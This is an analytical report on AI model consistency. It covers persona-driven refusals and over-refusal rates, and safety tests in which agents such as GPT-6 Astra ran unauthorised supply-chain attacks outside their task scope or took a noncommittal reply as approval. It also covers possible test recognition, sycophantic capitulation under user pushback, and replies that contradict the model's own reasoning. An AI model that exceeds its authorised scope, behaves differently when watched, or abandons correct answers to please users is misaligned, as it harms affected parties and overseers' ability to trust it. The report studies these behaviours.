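Llama 2 refused most of these items with or without a persona, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 refused almost only when they had one. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas, since the choice of model and task makes a larger difference. That is true across the whole set of models, but for someone who has already chosen Gemma 2 9B to rate offensive language, the persona accounts for nearly all the refusals.

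Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% across all the models for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one and 4.3% for a man. Mentioning race therefore seems to have affected refusals more than which race was mentioned, although the gap between Black and white personas was larger in some Llama models.

Prompts that let the model answer freely also drew more refusals than prompts that required a label, much as Röttger and colleagues found with the Political Compass Test. Some of these replies may not have been refusals on safety grounds, because the researchers counted any reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "as an AI". That would include replies that only asked for more context.

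Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less than older ones, and Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1% of the offensiveness items. But Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models. None of the 16 models is newer than 2024. Jordan found in 2026 that the older benchmarks of harmless but alarming-looking requests were close to saturated, which suggests that current models seldom refuse them. But Jordan used one fixed system prompt, so this doesn't show whether personas still affect refusals.

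### Earlier refusals in the same conversation

Jordan's main experiment tested whether a model responds differently to a smaller request after it has just refused a larger one. It covered nine commercial models and 60 fairly mild requests, which asked for critical opinions about kinds of institutions rather than for dangerous instructions.

Opus 5 and three other Anthropic models complied with the smaller request more often when it followed a refusal than when it opened the conversation. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less often after a refusal, and the other two models showed no clear change. The direction of the effect depended on model family, not size. The increase did not carry over to requests that the models had refused on public benchmarks, where Opus 5 complied less often.

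More caution after a refusal isn't always a fault, because a user's previous request can reveal a harmful purpose. But even a harmless factual question beforehand lowered compliance in all nine models, which is harder to justify.

Jordan interprets the pattern as the model staying consistent with its own previous turn. A developer might want a model to keep to the position it has taken in a conversation and also to give the same answer it would give in a new one, but these two aims can conflict.

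### Agents and the authorised task

An agent's limits are those of its authorised task, including which systems it may use and what it may do to them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on hacking challenges, each with a defined scope and rules. The agent has to keep every action within that scope after accepting a legitimate job, so refusing bad requests is not enough.

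In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. The quoted explanation gives no failure rate, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 exceeded its scope often or only more often than OpenAI would accept.

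AISI did publish rates for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and summarised its finding on 28 September under the title *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's systems rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack, outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks reached no real systems. AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs meant to block such actions, so the rates describe the models and not the products customers use.

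Like Fir and Oak's 90%, Astra's 29.2% attack rate is an average that could come from different patterns. Astra might attack in 29.2% of runs in every scenario, which would give an outcome consistency of 0.17, or it might always attack in some scenarios and never in others, which would give an outcome consistency of 1. An operator therefore needs the rate for each scenario as well as the average.

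If AISI ran each model equally often, 48 runs per model is the smallest number that fits both percentages, with attacks in 14 runs for Astra and 3 for Sol. With 48 independent runs each, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference between them is probably real. GPT-5.5's true rate could still be as high as about 7%, so the test might not distinguish it from Sol.

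A weaker model could score zero because it tried to complete an attack and failed, so a rise from one model to the next may partly reflect greater capability. Capability probably isn't the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra carried out unauthorised attack activities in general at a higher rate than the two older models.

Unclear instructions may explain some failures. In a separate AISI evaluation in July, agents with live internet access took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that all 19 came from a few connected behaviours. One run can contain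 many actions, so the 10 runs are a better guide to frequency than the 19 actions. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet, which AISI regards as a possible contributing cause.

In the later simulations, AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission, which neither of the older models ever did, but it sometimes treated a noncommittal automatic reply as approval. The failure rate does not distinguish between misreading a reply and never asking, although these are different faults.

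In OpenAI's own test, the two newer models ranked the other way round. The Tribune's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra model with advanced alignment and autonomous computing capabilities* quotes the company's launch announcement, which describes testing whether a model would go beyond its scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

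Both results can be correct, because the tests used different situations. Together they are good evidence against treating scope-keeping as a single trait that one number can measure. An agent that did nothing would also score 0%, so that score is little evidence of usefulness unless the tester checks that the agent does the authorised work.

Astra may also have behaved differently because it recognised a test. AISI calls this the main limitation of its simulations, though it thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside them. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, argues that some of Astra's apparently better-aligned behaviour is a warning sign. The problem may be growing, since the system card that thezvi quotes reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model acts differently when it recognises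 a test, repeating the test will make the measured rate more precise but no more representative of its behaviour elsewhere.

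## What happens when users push back?

Whether a model should change its answer when a user objects depends on whether the objection contains evidence. Suppose a user asks how many days February had in 1900. The correct answer is 28, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

- Warranted revision: the model says 29. The user points out the rule about 400, and the model checks it and changes its answer to 28.
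- Capitulation: the model says 28. The user replies, "I'm pretty sure it was 29," and the model apologises and agrees.
- Stubbornness: the model says 29. The user points out the rule, and the model insists that 1900 had a leap day because it divides by four.

A test that only counted changed answers would give the best score to a model that never changes its answers, even wrong ones. With an answer key, researchers can separate corrective changes (toward the correct answer) from corrupting ones (away from it). Even a corrective change can be unwarranted. A model that switches from 29 to the correct answer, 28, only because the user sounds confident might have switched the other way just as easily.

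### How much should a bare objection count?

An objection without reasons can still be weak evidence, because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its answer, $r$ the share of right answers that users object to, and $w$ the share of wrong answers that they object to. After an objection, the model's confidence should be

$$\frac{c\,r}{c\,r+(1-c)\,w}$$

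Suppose users object to half of all wrong answers and a tenth of right ones. After an objection, a model with 90% confidence in its answer should drop to 64% and keep the answer, while a model with 60% confidence should drop to 23% and abandon it. If users object to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection shouldn't change the model's confidence. In the main experiments below, the testers object whether or not the model is right, or push an answer they know to be wrong. Their objections are therefore no reason to change the answer, but the model doesn't have the information to determine this.

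*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) tests whether a model follows evidence even when it contradicts the user, with questions about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The user, a student in one version and a Nobel laureate in another, always favours the policy. The accompanying text supports the policy in half of the examples and opposes it in the other half, so a model that follows the text should change its position to match. In one example, the text opposed the policy, but the model still replied that the policy had merit.

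Researchers also have to decide what counts as giving in. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a user who asks how vaccines cause autism and a model that replies that the science is complex and still debated. The reply never says that vaccines cause autism, but the paper counts it as sycophantic because it presents a settled question as open. *FIGS* (2026) warns about the opposite error of treating sympathy as agreement. A model can tell a worried parent that the worry is understandable without endorsing the claim behind it.

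### Pressure on model judges

In *Jagged Judges* (August 2026), researchers at Meta tested how easily nine models changed their verdicts when acting as judges. The models judged whether content was unsafe or toxic, whether a machine had written a text, and how far answers to political questions hedged or refused. Each of the seven kinds of judgment had a yes-or-no scale and a five-point scale, for a total of 14 tasks.

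Each judge first gave a verdict without any pressure. The researchers then tried three trivial changes: rerunning the prompt, adding a random string of characters to the system prompt, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. These altered only 2 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

The researchers then used four scripted challenges, which they repeated for ten turns, and a mixture of all four. Finally, another model acted as a persuader and wrote each new challenge in response to the judge's last reply. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from the original after one turn and after ten. On the five-point scale, the researchers counted a verdict as different only if it moved by at least two points.

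| Challenge | Yes or no, turn 1 | Yes or no, turn 10 | Five points, turn 1 | Five points, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expertise | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of the four | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

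The most effective first challenge was the invented consensus, a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge. Repeating it worked better than mixing it with weaker challenges in 13 of the 14 tasks. The persuader was less effective at first but kept gaining over all ten turns.

The paper's headline figures are higher than most in the table. It reports that models changed 25 to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback and 62 to 91% under the persuader. These ranges match the spread across tasks when results are averaged over the nine judges, not the spread across models. The 25 to 71% range also seems to cover only the yes-or-no tasks under the invented consensus.

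The range for the persuader probably counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. Based on the paper's success rates, Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed about 36% of verdicts, Claude Opus 4.6 about 51% and GPT-5.4 about 65%. On average, a single persuader still changed about half of the verdicts, which is close to the results at turn 10 in the table.

Stability under reruns was a poor guide to stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest judge under trivial alterations, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure, the fourth-highest rate. Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the least steady under trivial alterations, changing 9%, yet it kept more of its verdicts under challenge than any other judge. A company that chose its judge by rerunning prompts could easily choose one that changes its verdicts when users push back.

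Reasoning may explain part of this reversal. The researchers switched it off in the OpenAI and Claude models but left it on in Grok 4.1 Reasoning and two Gemini models. Those three kept the most verdicts, an average of 79% to 81% across the six kinds of challenge, while Grok 4.1 without reasoning kept 65%. So the result for Opus may not hold when its extended thinking is on.

On the five datasets with an answer key, 56 to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges turned a right verdict into a wrong one, as did 70% of those under the persuader. If a challenge changes 30 verdicts out of 100 and 60% of those changes are from right to wrong, 18 right verdicts become wrong and 12 wrong ones become right, so the judge's accuracy falls by six percentage points.

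The paper concludes that sycophancy consistently outweighs accurate reassessment, but these percentages cannot establish that without the judges' starting accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, if a judge that is right 60% of the time reversed verdicts at random, 60% of its changes would also be corrupting. If it started at 80% accuracy, the same 60% would mean that it gave up wrong verdicts far more readily than right ones, although it would still lose accuracy overall.

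When challenged, models tended to change yes-or-no verdicts toward the stricter answer, such as "unsafe", but five-point ratings of the same content toward the more lenient end. This would matter in an automated appeals process for moderation decisions, though most model judges give one verdict and receive no objections.

The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates don't describe ordinary content. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the scripted challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often. The persuader changed them about as often as before, 70.3% compared with 69.7%, so hard items can't explain its success on that dataset.

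Verdicts were most likely to change on items where the nine judges had disagreed before being challenged. This disagreement had an average correlation of 0.59 with verdict changes, compared with 0.42 for disagreement between one judge's reruns. It may be reasonable for judges to give way sometimes on contested items, but the study had no human judges, so we don't know how often people would do the same.

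### When the model cannot check the claim

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (October 2026), Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether giving way depends more on the question, the model or the type of pressure. They gave eight models 200 items with reasoning switched off. The user first asked the question neutrally, then pushed a wrong answer or a particular opinion for three turns.

Of the 13 versions of the pressure, one only repeated the claim with growing insistence, eight added a fallacy such as an appeal to popularity, and four added emotion. Two other models judged whether each reply endorsed the user's claim. Three human annotators checked the models' shared labels on 120 replies, and a majority agreed with 118 of them. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model's last reply endorsed the claim, leaving out those in which its first reply already had.

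| What the user pushed | How the model could check it | Endorsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer about a settled fact | One lookup | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to an easy puzzle question | One clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a hard puzzle question | 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody has measured | No check possible | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | No check possible | 13.1% |
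| A personal choice | No check possible | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues compared the three factors with a statistical model that predicts when a language model will give way. Its fit, known as McFadden's $R^2$, is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{null}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the likelihood of the results under the statistical model and $L_{\text{null}}$ is their likelihood if every conversation had the same chance of ending in agreement. The fit was 0.523. It fell by 0.485 without the type of task, by 0.139 without the identity of the language model and by 0.009 without the type of pressure.

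The three losses add up to more than 0.523 because removing a factor also removes its interactions with the others. The choice of model hardly matters for settled facts, which all eight models kept affirming, but it matters a great deal for contested policies, where Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%.

The ranking also reflects the study's design. The tasks ranged from settled facts to personal choices, so results were bound to differ widely between them, while the 13 kinds of pressure changed only the introduction to an identically worded claim. None of them offered a sound argument, so the study can't show whether the models distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

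The puzzles give the best evidence that it matters how hard an answer is to check, because each easy question was paired with a hard one that used the same puzzle and clues. Yang and colleagues measured difficulty as the smallest number of clues needed to rule out the user's answer. The models endorsed the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. Every model did this more often on the hard questions.

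A model that gives way on a hard puzzle may not have known the answer to begin with. To check this, Yang and colleagues looked at whether the model had solved the same puzzle in its other conversations before any pressure began. Models endorsed the wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they usually solved, and in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they usually failed.

A model that can't solve a puzzle has some reason to defer to a confident user, just as a model that is 60% confident in its first answer has reason to switch. But it would be more accurate for the model to say it doesn't know than to endorse an answer it can't check. A single sycophancy rate counts both this deference and cases where a model abandons an answer it knows, although better puzzle-solving would fix only the deference.

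Yang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna again at maximum reasoning. On the hard puzzles, endorsement fell from 19.2% to zero for Sonnet and from 12.5% to zero for Luna. Luna also solved 98.1% of these puzzles before any pressure, up from 24.4%.

The drop for Sonnet is less certain because some of its replies, mostly on the largest problems, ran past the length limit and weren't recorded. Its drop was 7.8 percentage points in the conversations recorded under both settings. Neither model endorsed a wrong answer in any recorded conversation about a reasoning problem. This is strong evidence that reasoning helps these two models, but it doesn't show that reasoning would help others as much.

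With more reasoning, Sonnet's rate of endorsing users' personal choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while Luna's stayed at about 90%. A lower rate isn't obviously better. What the user wants is relevant to what the user should do, so a model that becomes more supportive after learning of a preference may be responding to useful information. Becoming more supportive would be a mistake if the choice were dangerous. In 303 conversations the model offered crisis resources, and in 53 of those it also endorsed the choice.

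A model that is steady in one setting may not be steady in another. Gemini 3 Flash was among the steadiest judges in the Meta study, but in this one it endorsed 99.5% of personal choices, the highest rate of all eight models. Its reasoning was turned on in the first study and off in the second, so the change in task may not explain the whole difference.

### Does it matter how the user objects?

Adding a fallacy or emotion to the user's pushback didn't make endorsement more likely in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Plain repetition led to endorsement in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% with a fallacy and 13.2% with emotion. Of the endorsements that remained at the end, 84% first appeared right after the user's first pushback.

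*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models that handle images as well as text. Simply stating the wrong answer changed 57.9% of answers in a single turn, compared with 45.1% for claimed authority and 39.8% for social pressure. With repeated pushback, social pressure became more effective than claimed authority, but simply stating the wrong answer remained the most effective of the three.

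In the Meta study, the invented consensus had a much stronger effect than mild doubt, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference may arise because mild doubt doesn't supply an alternative answer, whereas even the plainest pressure in Yang and colleagues' experiment included the answer the user wanted. The three invented reviewers also appeared to have examined the particular item, which would be evidence if they existed.

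Averages can hide large effects on particular models. When the user's mood changed from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed personal choices in 85% of its replies after the first push but only 30% after the second. When the user was in despair throughout, it endorsed them in 72% of its replies after the second push. The change of mood may have led the model to reconsider whether the choice was good for the user.

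### Climate facts and second chances

Models in other tests gave up established facts more often. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by UNESCO and University College London, challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. The challenges ranged from simple disagreement to claimed expertise and fabricated evidence, according to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news story republished by Global Issues. Every model abandoned correct answers at least sometimes, and some endorsed the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

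The most widely quoted figure is easy to misread. Global Issues explains that roughly eight in ten *of the answers that changed* did so at the first disagreement. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* instead reports that eight in ten models changed their responses, and Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models abandoned the facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed.

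IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenges. If accuracy started at about 90%, the models lost between 34% and 39% of their correct answers. Mild disagreement accounted for eight tenths of that loss, so it alone probably overturned around three in ten correct answers.

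That is still far above the 1.3% for settled facts in Yang and colleagues' study. Fabricated evidence can't be the main reason for the gap, since most of the changes came before the testers used any. Differences in the models, the wording or the rules for scoring a change may explain it. The climate questions may also have been harder to check than the science and civics facts in that study.

A model can revise its answers sensibly only if it can tell what a piece of evidence supports. When the climate researchers asked models whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, the strongest systems were right only 71 to 77% of the time. Models with that error rate will sometimes reject a good objection or accept a bad one, even if they have no tendency to please users.

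An older experiment shows why a test should include good objections as well as bad ones. University of Arizona News' *Study* describes how researchers repeatedly presented false statements to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven were more susceptible when the topic was obscure. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm a falsehood and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Companies have since replaced these models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

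Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. A model that changed every answer on request would do equally well, so interpreting this result also requires knowing how many correct answers the models keep when given the same request. *FIGS* credits another benchmark, SycoBench-600, with reporting both how selectively models correct themselves and how often they give in.

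Some of the Arizona models also accepted a false statement and later rejected it in the same conversation. A test that records only the final answer misses these reversals. In Yang and colleagues' study, the share of conversations with an endorsement rises from 13.2% to 16.5% if an endorsement after any of the three pushes counts. Ambiguous answers can also distort scores. DeepSeek R1 scored as the most persuadable model in the Arizona experiment, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

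### Do models have core beliefs?

The philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web. Changing a belief at the edge, such as where a friend lives, would affect few others, while changing one near the centre would force many others to change. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote about "hinge" propositions, such as "I have hands", which people take for granted whenever they investigate anything else.

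In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for core beliefs in language models. They call a belief core if giving it up would force the believer to revise many others. Being certain of a belief doesn't make it core. They expect a core belief to survive a general sceptical argument even when the believer can't answer the argument.

The researchers tried to talk models out of five facts: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They chose the fact about Madrid as the least central of the five. They argued that a model only repeats patterns from its training data, appealed to friendship and trust, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its style of arguing. They gave no specific evidence against any of the facts.

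Researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship alone could move all of them. Some of the newer models rejected those appeals and explained why. The researchers then used longer sequences of sceptical arguments and eventually got every model to give way.

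This is good evidence that some newer models resist the original tactics better. It doesn't measure how much better, because the researchers adapted their challenges to the replies and pressed the resistant models harder. They also counted suspending judgment about a true claim as capitulation, so a model that declined to take a position on whether the Earth is round would count the same as one that called it flat.

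For their main result, Sokol and colleagues used a strict criterion, running each conversation five times and counting a capitulation if it happened in any run. By the same arithmetic as pass@5, a model with a 10% chance of giving way in each independent run has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five. Over all five facts, or 25 conversations, the same model would have a 93% chance of giving way at least once and being counted among the models that failed.

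Sokol and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike, so the runs weren't fully independent. They also write that the routes to capitulation were reproducible across runs, which suggests that some rates were well above 10%. But they don't report the frequencies, and they acknowledge that their criterion can't estimate them. Their description of the procedure is also inconsistent. According to the methods section, each run stopped when the model gave way, but according to a figure caption, every dialogue continued for 20 turns.

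The results support the conclusion that these beliefs weren't immune to pressure. Sokol and colleagues go further and treat this as evidence that the beliefs aren't core, since the models gave them up without specific counterevidence. But Quine thought that even the most central beliefs could in principle be revised, so an occasional failure after a long adversarial conversation doesn't settle whether a belief is central. A model might also be pretending to agree. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical replies but concede that they couldn't detect unmarked pretence.

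The study had no human comparison group, although it relies on a contrast with how people protect their beliefs. People sometimes say things they don't believe to please a friend or end an argument. Sokol and colleagues predict that people given the same script would more often keep the belief while admitting they couldn't answer the argument. They note that no model did this when it capitulated, but that is true by definition, because a model that kept the belief would not have capitulated.

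The study also lacks a comparison with peripheral beliefs, which would test more directly whether a belief is core. If a model gave up its claim about a museum's opening hours after two turns but maintained that 2 + 2 = 4 for fifteen turns of the same script, its arithmetic belief would be more resistant to pushback, even if it eventually gave that up too. If it gave up both equally quickly, Sokol and colleagues' conclusion would be much more convincing.

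## Does the reasoning stay the same as well as the answer?

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Two traces can end in the same answer but contain reasons that would lead to different answers in other cases. Suppose a patient with uncontrolled epilepsy tells his doctor that he still drives. A user asks a model twice whether the doctor should inform the licensing authority, and the model says yes both times.

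- In trace A, the model argues that a seizure at the wheel could kill someone, and that this outweighs the patient's privacy.
- In trace B, the model argues that every driver accepts a rule requiring doctors to report the condition, so the patient has already consented.

Now suppose the patient has sold his car and keeps the licence only as identification. The doctor should keep quiet according to the reasoning in trace A, because nobody is in danger, but should still report him according to the reasoning in trace B, because the rule covers everyone with a licence. A tester who compared only the first two answers would have missed this difference.

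| What a researcher can compare | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Seizures cause crashes | Drivers accept the reporting rule |
| Considerations weighed | Safety against privacy | Consent only |
| Order of steps | Facts of the case first | General rule first |
| Strategy | Compare outcomes | Apply a rule |
| Link from the last step to the answer | Supports "inform" | Supports "inform" |

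The link in the last row can fail separately, when a trace argues for one answer and the reply gives another.

Comparing reasoning steps means comparing their meaning, because a model can word the same argument in many ways. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes estimating whether each of two claims implies the other. Simpler measures of text similarity can rate "the doctor must report this" and "the doctor must not report this" as nearly the same.

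### Labelling the steps

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B work through 1,200 moral scenarios in four prescribed steps. Another model then labelled the reasoning in each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The theory with the most points changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of traces.

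This is less erratic than it sounds. The leading theory typically got only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small difference in scoring could put another theory ahead. The instructions for the third step also asked the model to consider multiple perspectives, which encourages switching.

It's unclear whether the switches were reasonable, because human reviewers and the automatic scorer disagreed. The reviewers approved 94.4% of the switches in a sample. The automatic score for justified switches averaged only 0.19 for Llama, and almost all of that came from traces with no switch, which automatically scored 1, so the scorer rejected nearly every switch.

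Keeping to one theory isn't necessarily better. In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models, accuracy was 60.8% when the models could mix theories and 53.4% when they had to use only one. The second figure averages over all five theories, including any that suited a scenario badly, so the models might do better with a well-chosen theory. The main study ran each scenario only once per model, so it doesn't show whether a model would use the same mixture of theories if given the same scenario again.

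### Turning a trace into a graph

A graph can also record which steps depend on which. *Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used graphs to test whether mathematical reasoning keeps its structure when a model reasons in another language. In an invented example, a user asks for the total price of a $50 shirt after the shop takes off 20% and then adds 10% tax.

A strong model writes five solutions in English. A second model turns each solution into a graph of checkable facts, with an arrow from each fact to any fact that depends on it. The second model then looks for those facts in the trace under test. Suppose this trace wrongly calculates the tax on the original price, giving 50 − 10 + 5 = 45.

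| Fact in the reference graph | Depends on | In the trace |
|---|---|---|
| A. The price is $50 | | Established |
| B. The discount is 20% | | Established |
| C. The discounted price is $40 | A, B | Missing |
| D. The tax rate is 10% | | Established |
| E. The tax is $4 | C, D | Wrong ($5) |
| F. The total is $44 | C, E | Wrong ($45) |

The trace establishes three of the six facts, so its first score is 0.5. The second score is the share of arrows for which the trace establishes both facts in a workable order. It does this for none of the six arrows, so this score is 0. The third score is the share of relevant mathematical actions that are harmful. If the model counts the trace's three correct statements and two wrong calculations as five actions, this score is 0.4.

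Another trace might multiply $50 by 0.8 and then by 1.1, which gives the right total without stating the tax. Zhang and colleagues use the closest of the five graphs to avoid penalising valid alternatives like this. The method can therefore detect missing steps but may not detect a change from one valid strategy to another.

The study tested three Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters in 12 languages. When the problem stayed in English and only the reasoning language changed, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on medium-difficulty problems fell from 53.6% in English to 2.0% in Swahili and Telugu. With the problem in Swahili or Telugu and the reasoning in English, accuracy was 29.2%, so misreading the problem can't explain most of the failures. Graphs of the reasoning showed that in languages with little training data, it tended to omit necessary facts, break dependencies and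 add harmful steps.

A missing fact lowers both of the first two scores, because no arrow attached to it can be satisfied. A trace that established a random 70% of the facts in perfect order would satisfy only about 49% of the arrows. A low second score is therefore weak evidence that the model put its steps in the wrong order.

### Rerunning the same problem

Models take different routes to the same answer even when the prompt is identical. In *SliceGraph*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) ran three small models 64 times on each of 318 mathematics and science problems. They divided each trace into 256-token slices and linked slices that activated similar sets of units inside the model. They then grouped runs that passed through similar regions of the resulting graph into "process families".

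In 85.5% of the 954 combinations of problem and model, the correct runs with the same answer fell into more than one family. With 64 runs, a few unusual ones can be enough to cause this. The share of pairs of these runs that came from different families is more informative. It averaged 76.6% across the combinations with at least two such runs.

Many of these differences would not matter to a reader. When people compared pairs from different families, they saw different high-level strategies in only 47.6% of the clear cases. Applying that rate to the 76.6% suggests that people would see different strategies in a little over a third of pairs. This estimate is rough because the comparison covered only eight problems.

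Runs can also differ in how directly they reach the solution. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, turned traces on logic puzzles into graphs of claims and measured

$$\eta = \frac{\log |V| - H}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|}$$

$|V|$ is the number of claims in the trace, $|C^*|$ is the number needed to state the solution, and $H$ is the entropy of the logical flow, which is higher when the reasoning spreads over more claims. Suppose a trace has 100 claims and the solution needs 10. Then $\eta$ is 0 if the flow spreads evenly over all 100 claims, about 0.52 if it spreads evenly over 30, and 1 if it concentrates on 10.

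Berdoz and colleagues show two runs in which Qwen3 235B solved the same puzzle, once with a focused trace and once with a diffuse one. This example doesn't show how common the difference is. The graphs also contain errors. People checked 200 of the inferences the software extracted and found 75.5% fully correct, marking an inference incorrect if even one premise was missing.

### When the trace holds and the answer folds

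When a user pushes back, a model's answer can contradict the last step of its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) includes an example in which Qwen3 32B correctly answered a question about where the body has tonsillar tissue. The user then asked, "Are you sure?" In its trace, the model worked through the options again and settled on C, the right answer, but it answered D in its reply.

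Li and colleagues tested three open models on 700 general-knowledge questions, 700 harder ones from MMLU-Pro and 700 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They followed the first answer with eight rounds of pushback, such as doubt, emotional appeals, claimed expertise and wrong suggestions, none of which contained new evidence.

For each round, Li and colleagues recorded whether the reply was right and whether the trace supported the right answer. A model scored each trace by reading it, without the question or the answer key, and naming the option that the trace settled on. They call a right trace with a wrong reply "unfaithful capitulation". Their main measure is how often the first switch from a right reply to a wrong one was an unfaithful capitulation. The table shows the results for Qwen3 32B.

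| Questions | Thinking | Answers that flipped | First flips with a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but multiplying the two percentages gives a smaller change. On general knowledge, flips with a correct trace rose from about 3.9% to 6.1% when thinking was on, while all other flips fell from about 26% to 6%. Thinking mainly prevented flips in which the reasoning also went wrong, so the mismatched ones became a larger share of a smaller total.

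The other two models flipped less often, so their results are less certain. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS 20B had a correct trace in 9 of 17 first flips (52.9%), and Gemma 4 31B had one in 2 of 9 (22.2%). Gemma's separate thinking mode was off, so it wrote its reasoning in the reply.

Errors by the trace reader can't explain most of the mismatches. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o read 100 of the mismatched traces, it named the same option as the trace reader in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and named a different option in one.

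They also checked the probabilities Qwen assigned to the answer letters immediately after the trace. The right letter was the most probable in 84% of the mismatched cases, and its probability averaged 0.82 across all the mismatched cases. Random sampling would still pick a different letter about one time in five at that probability, and the researchers were looking only at cases where it had. Without a round that just repeated the question, it's hard to tell how many mismatches were due to chance. But they were concentrated in rounds where the user suggested a particular wrong letter, which chance alone wouldn't explain.

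Li and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch by having the model rewrite the reply to agree with the trace. On the general-knowledge questions, 13% of the rewrites corrected an answer and 56% made a correct answer wrong. They suggest that the model sometimes picks up the user's wrong option when it rewrites, because the trace mentions that option as well as the right one.

### When the reasoning moves with the answer

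*Talked Out of the Truth* reports almost the opposite result for five models that handle images. Its judges labelled reasoning as sycophantic if the model reworked it to fit the user's wrong claim instead of checking that claim against the image. The rates of sycophantic reasoning and sycophantic answers differed by an average of only 1.39 percentage points after one message and 0.77 points in longer conversations.

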